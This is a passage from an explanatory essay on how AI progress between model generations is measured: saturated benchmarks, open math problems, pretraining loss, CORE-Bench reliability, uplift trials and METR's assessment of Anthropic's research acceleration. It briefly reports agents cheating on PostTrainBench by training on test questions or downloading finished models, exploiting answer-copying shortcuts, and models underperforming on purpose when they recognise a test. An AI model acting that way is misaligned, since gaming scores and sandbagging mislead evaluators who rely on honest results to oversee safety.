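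A constant gap like that would not affect a comparison between two models, because it would shorten both horizons by the same factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If he is right, a new model's lead over its predecessor on METR's tasks overstates how much more of OpenAI's own work it can do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) takes a more direct approach, giving people different models and comparing how far they get with the same job.

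## Unsolved problems and tests with no top score

METR kept its scale useful by finding longer tasks. Epoch AI looked for other ways to keep tests hard in its May 2026 essay on classic reasoning benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks shared four features: the questions contained only text, a program could easily grade the answers, experts needed several hours at most, and experts did better than models. Epoch AI argued that this combination no longer produces tests that challenge the best models, so a new test has to give up at least one feature.

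Later scores support the diagnosis. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPQA Diamond scores between 92.6 and 96.0 percent for six models from three companies. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on tier 4 of FrontierMath.

### Giving up one feature at a time

Adding pictures is probably the easiest change to make. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40 percent. Limited experiments suggested that a person can do this in well under half an hour.

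Scores on some visual tests have risen sharply since May. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 at transcribing printed sheet music for string quartets, where 1 is a perfect transcription. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar small games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. OpenAI used its own scaffold for Astra, with two settings changed, so the software may explain part of the jump. The test separated those models clearly, but Astra's successor can barely improve on 99.9 percent. Evaluators could still count how many actions each model needs to finish a game, since that number can keep falling after the percentage reaches its limit. Astra already needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

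Longer tasks have shown differences between models, but scores on some are nearing the maximum. On GraphWalks, which fills a model's working memory with data and tests it on that data, Epoch AI notes that earlier models scored below 40 percent and Claude Mythos Preview about 80 percent. On OpenAI's own test of this kind, at the greatest length, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra 96.3 percent. Epoch AI expected such tests to stop separating models and suggested others. A model could play a long series of card games such as Magic: the Gathering, which would show whether it improves with practice as people do. It could also write a C compiler, which would be compared with the ones programmers commonly use.

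A test can also include work that a program cannot grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI suggests entering models in other contests where people already judge one another's work, such as best-paper awards, law reviews and short-story competitions. The old and new models will usually both lose, so the judges' marks for each entry would be more useful than the prize results.

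The remaining option is to stop requiring that experts do better than the models, either by scoring solutions on a scale that continues past the best human result or by setting problems that nobody has solved.

### Scoring how good a solution is

Epoch AI names three benchmarks that score the quality of a solution. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can train another model, ALE-Bench measures how well it can write programs for problems such as routing and scheduling, and AlgoTune measures how much it can speed up numerical software.

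In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours on one high-end AI processor to train the model for a benchmark, such as a set of competition mathematics problems. The agent's score is a weighted average of the trained models' benchmark results, taken over several small models and benchmarks.

The companies that made the small models also released versions they had trained themselves, which average 51.1 percent. Among the early agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 10 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 about 23 percent. An agent that reached 51.1 percent would match the companies' engineers, but Epoch AI points out that agents could score higher. The test could then rank agents that all do better than the engineers. It also gives partial credit, so two agents that both fall short of the engineers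 can still get very different scores.

These scores can also level off. The PostTrainBench score will stop rising below 100 percent because a small model can learn only a limited amount in ten hours. ALE-Bench ranks a model's programs against those that people wrote for past contests, so a model that beats every contestant cannot rise further in the ranking, although its programs may still improve.

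AlgoTune's scoring formula creates a ceiling of its own. If a model makes n programs run s₁, s₂, … sₙ times as fast, its score is the harmonic mean:

score = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Suppose half the programs are already as fast as they can be. A model that makes the other half 10 times as fast scores 1.82, and one that makes them 100 times as fast scores 1.98. No model can reach 2. The ordinary average would avoid this ceiling, but one very large speed-up could then outweigh all the other results. Comparing two models program by program is better.

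Effort matters more here than on a pass-or-fail test, because an agent can nearly always improve its solution a little by working longer. The two models therefore need the same budget. Agents may also cheat to raise their scores. On PostTrainBench, some agents trained the small model on the test questions or downloaded its makers' finished version.

Some questions in pure mathematics have scores of this kind. For more than a decade, the best proven bound was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. A later model could lower it again, though never below 2. But that model would start from the published proof for 186, so its improvement would not be directly comparable with Astra's.

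### Problems with no known answer

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, a program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one, but a computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

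Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board reviews them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem must interest mathematicians for its own sake and have resisted serious attempts to solve it. Contributors also estimate how many people have seriously tried, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100, and how long the best-suited mathematician would need to solve it.

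Once a problem's solution is published, the problem becomes unreliable for comparing model generations, because the solution may enter the newer model's training data. The models should therefore try new problems at the same time, before the answers circulate, and with similar amounts of computing. These problems could come from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems real research questions from mathematics.

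OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in computer security. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 100 percent. Concerned that models might have seen the older flaws in training, OpenAI tested both on a new set of flaws from the previous three months. Sol scored 5.5 percent and Astra 39.0 percent, a large gap that still leaves room for a later model to score higher. The comparison is fair only if the flaws are newer than both models' training data.

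Small batches of problems rarely show which model is better. Suppose the old model solves 10 percent of the problems in a batch, the new one solves 30 percent, and their successes are independent. A batch of ten would typically produce only three or four problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and the paired test for saved failures needs at least six to reach significance. Even 44 problems, with about 15 such disagreements, would give only about a 65 percent chance of a significant result. Epoch AI's whole collection had 50 problems in July.

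### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Evaluators can also count how many well-known problems have been resolved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

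At that rate the other 68 would last about 13 months, though the rate could rise as models improve or fall once only the hardest problems remain. Less famous problems are plentiful. Bespoke Labs collected the 14,865 open problems in its *ConjectureBench* in two days.

Problems that make good tests are much scarcer. Epoch AI's mathematicians have to write a verifier for each one, and by September they had removed five. Two had verifiers that could miss correct solutions, two were not important enough, and one might have had no solution small enough for its verifier to check. Verifiers also work best when the answer is an object, such as a matrix or a counterexample, and most AI results in mathematics are of other kinds. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results on djbinder's 300 most-discussed problems, and the rest would need another kind of grading.

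A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI published in October 2026. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of them. By the time of the article, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. If models write more of their proofs in Lean, evaluators will be able to use many more of the problems in collections like ConjectureBench.

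The count of 32 is strong evidence that AI can now do mathematics it could not do before, because mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades. But the count does not measure a model's ability, because it depends on how many problems people give the model. Leech and colleagues report that the model in OpenAI's release tried about 4,000 problems, so its results on 372 make a success rate of 9 percent. If OpenAI had given it 8,000 similar problems, its count would have roughly doubled. Only 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6 percent, and another 27 percent covered special cases. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent, but the difference does not show that the model had become worse, since the rate depends on which problems it tries.

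Failures matter as much as successes, but they are harder to find. Epoch AI stopped showing failed attempts on its website in June 2026. Successes also differ in how much computing they took. A typical result in OpenAI's release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, while a major theorem about the Riemann zeta function came from a different procedure and probably took far more.

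It can also be unclear who should get credit for a solution. In August, Epoch AI credited people with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a structure in algebra, because the solvers could not separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and recommended counting these as AI solutions when an analysis has only two categories, human and AI. An analyst could then see a rise in AI solutions that came only from the new rule. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models. That proof adds to AI's total, but it doesn't show whether one public Claude model is better than the one before.

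### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Prediction loss gives a graded score rather than a pass or fail. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers train a large language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later training turns the base model into an assistant.

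Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the evaluator looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss over N tokens is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose the model is given "I" and assigns "really" a probability of 20 percent, then assigns "like" 30 percent and "chocolate" 5 percent. The three negative logarithms are 1.61, 1.20 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 1.94, also called log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.94, or about 7, which means the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

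A language model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the correct token at each point in a text, and an evaluator can measure it over millions of tokens. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 90 percent and its successor gives it 95 percent, the successor gets a better score, even though both models' best guess was correct. The loss can therefore reveal small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. It has a lower limit because nobody can predict text perfectly, but we don't know what that limit is.

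### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. OpenAI tested the models on part of its own code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with OpenAI staff, explains that the company chose its internal code because it knows the code is not public, so the models should not have learned it in training.

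overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability these steps look small. The typical chance that the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) was 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the model at 0.76.

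*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, although the two models were almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,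 had described the model of around March 2026 similarly. This plausibly explains much of the jump. If it is right, the fast rate may not last once OpenAI has caught up. Whatever the cause, the 2026 models are still much better predictors than the earlier ones.

The Epoch index has not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. In any case, equal steps in loss need not be equal steps in ability, as Lewis argued, so a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean that ability is growing seven times as fast.

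### Why outsiders can rarely use it

To calculate the loss, an evaluator needs the base model's probability for every token in the test text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually sell access only to the finished assistant, and they rarely publish the loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's. The two curves still don't show which company's model predicts better, because loss depends on the text. To compare the models, Anthropic would have to test its own on OpenAI's private code, or both companies would have to agree on another text that neither had trained on.

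The way a model divides text into tokens also changes the result. If a new model divides the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens and predicts the whole text equally well, its loss per token will be 11 percent higher. A loss of 0.91 would rise to 1.01, a larger change than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

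Outsiders can do the calculation for models whose developers release the base version. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured 19 of them, using only text written after all the models' training data ended and adjusting for the models' different tokenizers. The results on code, web pages and other text agreed closely. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's record, since critics had suggested its newer models might do well on code only because they had trained on more of it.

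Comparing models by loss can still mislead when their training data differ. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ordinary benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The changes in data that seem to be a major source of progress therefore also make loss hard to compare.

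### What happens after pretraining

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to reason through problems and write working programs. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model, o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-5.2, one of the two models Willison named as the November turning point, would have looked hardly better than GPT-4 if judged by loss alone.

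Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. About half of the progress (52 percent, with an interval from 35 to 75) therefore came without any improvement in loss. He doubts that this figure applies exactly to the leading closed models.

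If developers agreed to limit how low loss can go, as Pachocki suggests, they would also have a reason to seek more of their gains from reinforcement learning, and loss would miss more of the difference between generations. They could also make the loss look worse on purpose. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, but could still be extremely capable.

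## Reliability, cost and effect on real work

When two models get the same score, one may still cost less to run, give more dependable results or save its users more time. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences on CORE-Bench Hard after Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly solved it. They argue against retiring a benchmark once its top scores bunch together, because it can still help people choose between accurate agents.

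### Faults that only stronger agents exposed

To reproduce a paper in CORE-Bench Hard, an agent has to install the right software, run the code with only the README as a guide, and answer questions about the results, such as which group of patients had the highest median on some measure. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, suggested that authors could use such an agent to check their work before publication. The task was still hard in 2025: *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 26.7 percent with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that came with the benchmark.

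As agents improved, Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of the best ones, using language models to flag suspicious steps and checking the results by hand. They found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong reference answers, grading mistakes and impossible tasks. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file that already contained it. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough for these flaws to affect their scores, since an agent that can't install the software fails whether or not the reference answer is right.

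The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new, but its top scores were still close together. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 with CORE-Agent, and several other agents solved 38. The researchers also built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), a set of 19 tasks mostly from engineering, physics and economics, to see whether developers had merely adapted their agents to the original fields. All 12 agents tested on it solved at least 16 tasks, so the skill seems to carry over. But 19 tasks are too few to rank good agents. Under the paired test for saved failures, an agent with a perfect score is significantly better only than agents that fail at least six tasks.

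Even the corrected tasks are easier than checking an arbitrary paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a site that hosts ready-to-run research code, which favours projects that already work. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data. A high score therefore shows that an agent can get working code to run, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent would recognise a result that can't be reproduced.

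### An improvement that depends on the scaffold

Nadgir and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 and its successor with the same three scaffolds. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 39:

| Scaffold | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 32 | 39 |
| Claude Code | 35 | 36 |
| OpenCode (open source) | 32 | 32 |

With CORE-Agent, all seven disagreements favour the newer model (p = 0.016), which is fair evidence of an improvement. Someone who used only OpenCode would have seen no improvement. The reasoning settings may explain part of this difference, because Opus 4.5 ran with extra reasoning in OpenCode and Opus 4.6 did not, while neither model had it with CORE-Agent.

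At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved only 20 tasks with CORE-Agent, compared with 37 with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Judging from the logs, the gap may be due to how the model read its results. It looked at a picture of a chart, instead of taking the number from the program's text output, in 56 percent of cases with CORE-Agent and 1 percent with Codex CLI. Reading charts worked well when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned that code.

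Agents in CORE-Agent were also more likely to respond to an error by rewriting the paper's program. Across all the scaffolds, rewriting succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for fixing the specific fault. The gap was just as large on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests it is not just a result of agents rewriting more often on hard tasks.

The study has weaker evidence for another finding, that a scaffold changes which tasks a model can solve. Nadgir and colleagues infer this because Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but the two sets of results differed on 12 tasks. If the model had an independent 82 percent chance of solving each task, two runs with the *same* scaffold would differ on about 11 or 12 tasks by chance. Models are usually more consistent than that, so the scaffold probably caused some of the 12 differences,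 but measuring how many would require repeated runs with each scaffold.

### What a correct answer costs

GPT-5.3-Codex at medium reasoning and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning each solved 38 tasks, but the older model cost about 60 percent less. A user with this kind of work therefore had no reason to pay for GPT-5.4 at that setting. Because the reasoning settings differed, the result doesn't show that the new generation is less efficient.

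Agents can rank differently by dollar cost than by tokens used, because developers charge different prices and some scaffolds reuse stored text at a discount while CORE-Agent does not. Dollar cost is the better guide to which model to buy, but a price cut can lower it without any change to the model, so token counts are better for judging whether the model itself has changed.

The price of a run is also only part of the cost, because somebody has to deal with the failures. If a run costs c, the success rate is p and putting a failure right costs h, the average cost of a finished task is

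c + (1 − p)h

Suppose the old model costs $1 a run and succeeds 95 percent of the time, while the new one costs $3 and succeeds 98 percent of the time. If each failure costs $100 in someone's time, the average total cost per run is $6 for the old model and $5 for the new one. If each failure costs $50, the averages are $3.50 and $4. The choice depends on a difference of three percentage points in success rate, which a 39-task benchmark has almost no chance of detecting.

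### Four measures of reliability

Nadgir and colleagues also ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each in Codex CLI, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. They used four measures:

- *Outcome consistency* is how often repeated runs of a task get the same verdict, whether right or wrong.
- *Resource consistency* is how steady the number of tokens is from run to run.
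- *Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate.
- *Discrimination*, in a different sense from the one that applies to tests, is whether an agent states higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

Two agents that both succeed 90 percent of the time can differ widely on the first measure. One might always solve the same nine tasks in ten and always fail the other, so its users can learn which tasks to avoid. The other agent might have a 90 percent chance of success on every task. Two of its runs on the same task will then have the same outcome only 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and its users can't tell which task will fail next.

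In the study, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, in both verdicts and tokens. Its consistency in verdicts follows partly from its accuracy, because an agent that nearly always succeeds will nearly always get the same verdict. When accuracy is close to 100%, measuring consistency in verdicts therefore adds little information beyond accuracy.

Confidence can show differences between models that pass rates do not. The agents succeeded in 93 percent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1 percent. They were less confident after more of their commands had failed, although these failures were unrelated to the final result. No agent did better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures, but this result is imprecise because there were so few failures. A user who wants to catch the 7 percent of wrong answers currently has to check every answer. A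 successor with the same accuracy that could identify its doubtful answers would save much of that work.

### Twice as fast with an agent

An *uplift study* measures how much people's work changes when they have AI. Researchers decide at random which people may use it, or which tasks they may use it for, and then compare the time taken and the quality of the results. Without random assignment, people would tend to use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help, and the comparison would mix up the effect of the AI with the choice of task. Assigning tasks at random lets researchers compare each person with themselves, so differences in speed between workers don't affect the result. Assigning people at random requires a larger study, but it stops anyone from saving particular tasks for later.

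Nadgir and colleagues ran a small study of the first kind. Five of them each worked on ten papers from a pool of 20 in machine learning and social science, trying to reproduce one result per paper. Each used Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 for five papers and no generative AI for the other five. The pool was not limited to papers that had already been reproduced, which avoids the selection bias in CORE-Bench.

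The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent. The study's standard error gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7, so the agent almost certainly saved these people time. The estimate is probably too low because sessions were limited to three hours. None of the 25 sessions with the agent reached the limit, but five of the 25 without AI did, and those five were recorded as three hours long no matter how much longer they would have taken. If each had needed six hours, the ratio would be about 2.4.

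In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work, so the trial mostly measured what happens when people delegate a job. The trial could not measure quality, because nobody had established what the correct results were. The participants also wrote the study and knew when they had the agent. Because the trial compared the agent with no AI at all, it can't show whether GPT-5.4 helps more than GPT-5.2 would have.

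### A slowdown in 2025 and an unclear result in 2026

METR found the opposite effect in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. This result is now historical, since it measured the effect of early 2025 tools. The kind of work may also matter. METR's programmers knew their code thoroughly, while Nadgir and colleagues were running strangers' programs and found the agent useful for setting up the software in every session.

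In a February update, METR (2026) described its attempt to repeat the trial. From August 2025, it recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but it considers the data unreliable.

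The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed to this. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If AI cut the time for 70 percent of equally long tasks by 5 percent and for the rest by 80 percent, the overall saving would be 27.5 percent. But if developers withheld all the tasks with the 80 percent saving, the study would find a saving of only 5 percent.

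*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, fits this explanation. It estimated a 6 percent speedup overall but 12 percent on tasks where the developers had predicted, before the random assignment, that AI would save a lot of time, which are the tasks they had most reason to withhold.

Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers started an agent on one task and did something else while they waited, so the hours they recorded no longer matched their effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models "cause material acceleration". That is plausible given what the developers told METR, but the trial's figures don't establish it, since both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

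### What replaced the trial

METR listed six alternatives: shorter and more intensive experiments, records of how people use AI, better questionnaires, fixed tasks, tests of agents working alone, and random assignment of people rather than individual tasks. It later ran a fixed-task study. When everyone gets the same job, nobody can hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most, though the job may not resemble their usual work.

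Records of work are quicker to collect than trial data. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and used three models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than an estimated 24 hours of work. This method needs no volunteers and can be repeated for every release. But the engineers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they may have produced code that they would not have considered worth 24 hours of their own time.

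Such figures also depend on strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

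### Too slow for two neighbouring models

To inform a release decision, an uplift study would have to compare the new model with its predecessor, and the difference between successive models is usually much smaller than the difference between a model and no AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a further 10 percent cut in working time, a trial would need nearly three times as many tasks as METR's 47 newly recruited developers supplied, judging by the confidence interval for that group.

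METR's second trial took about six months from its start to the update. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during that time. A trial of that length comparing the first two would finish after users had moved on to the third. Participants also need practice with a new model before their task times are informative, as Willison's change of mind about Opus 4.5 suggests. A developer that wants results before release has to give outsiders a model it has not yet judged safe.

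A trial could more easily compare models several generations apart, because a bigger gap takes far fewer tasks to detect. But the result would come too late to affect the releases in between.

### When a test can no longer rule anything out

Developers also use tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as carrying out AI research without human help. If a model fails all 50 tasks in a test, its success rate on similar tasks is probably below 6 percent (the 95 percent confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of tasks). If the dangerous work is harder than those tasks, the developer can reasonably conclude that the model can't do it. A model that passes all 50 probably succeeds at more than 94 percent of similar tasks, but the result sets no upper limit on its other abilities.

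A low score shows the limit of a model's ability only if the evaluators have got the best out of it. For example, GPT-5 scored 26.7 percent on CORE-Bench Hard in 2025, but with Codex CLI it later solved 84.6 percent of the tasks in v1.1. Models may also hold back when they recognise a test, and METR has been improving its automated monitors to catch deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic ran out of such tests with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its evaluations had ruled out ASL-4, the next level of risk in its safety policy, for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those evaluations. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

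### Asking the staff

A survey has advantages here. The researchers had used the model on their own work, which no benchmark covers, and Anthropic could question them within days. The researchers could also consider qualities that are hard to score, such as judgement and persistence.

But 16 people from one company share the same tools and colleagues, so they may make the same mistakes. In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It added that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The same objections apply to a poll of 16. Outsiders also had trouble checking the rest of the case because Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence,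 according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. A question about full automation is also weak for comparing generations, because researchers would presumably have said no about Opus 4.5 as well, so a no about Opus 4.6 can't show how much closer it came. Asking the same people how much less they would get done if they went back to the previous model would reveal more.

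### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters can give an estimate before a model exists, which leaves time to prepare, and others can later check whether they were right. But their recent record on AI has been poor, and they have mostly underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would stay below 40 hours. In March she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by then, and by November METR had found models that could finish a task that takes a person a working week.

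Forecasts also depend on the tests they are meant to replace. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range Cotra had considered likely for the whole year. When the measurement is that uncertain, it can take a long time to discover that a forecast was wrong.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside assessor with access to a company's internal data can avoid some of these problems. From August to October 2026, a METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and saw data on computing, staffing and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models.

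METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain it.

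Almost every estimate is above 1, so some acceleration is likely. The factor of two is much less certain because it compares rates on an index whose units may not be equal, as Lewis objects, and it covers only tasks with clear answers.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that scores from internal models helped to raise an estimate from about 1.7, the earlier figure in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9. He notes that the internal scores also made it hard to argue, as one could from public models alone, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The scores surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

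Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, because other groups can't check its conclusion as they could by rerunning a benchmark. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work, and METR needs the cooperation of AI companies for future assessments. None of this shows that the conclusion is biased.

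The comparison with Anthropic's own account is still a good argument for outside assessors. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Only a reader with both versions could have noticed that the public one was more confident.

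The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly accounts for the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by then.

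The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no measurement available this autumn could have shown whether the threshold had been met. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.
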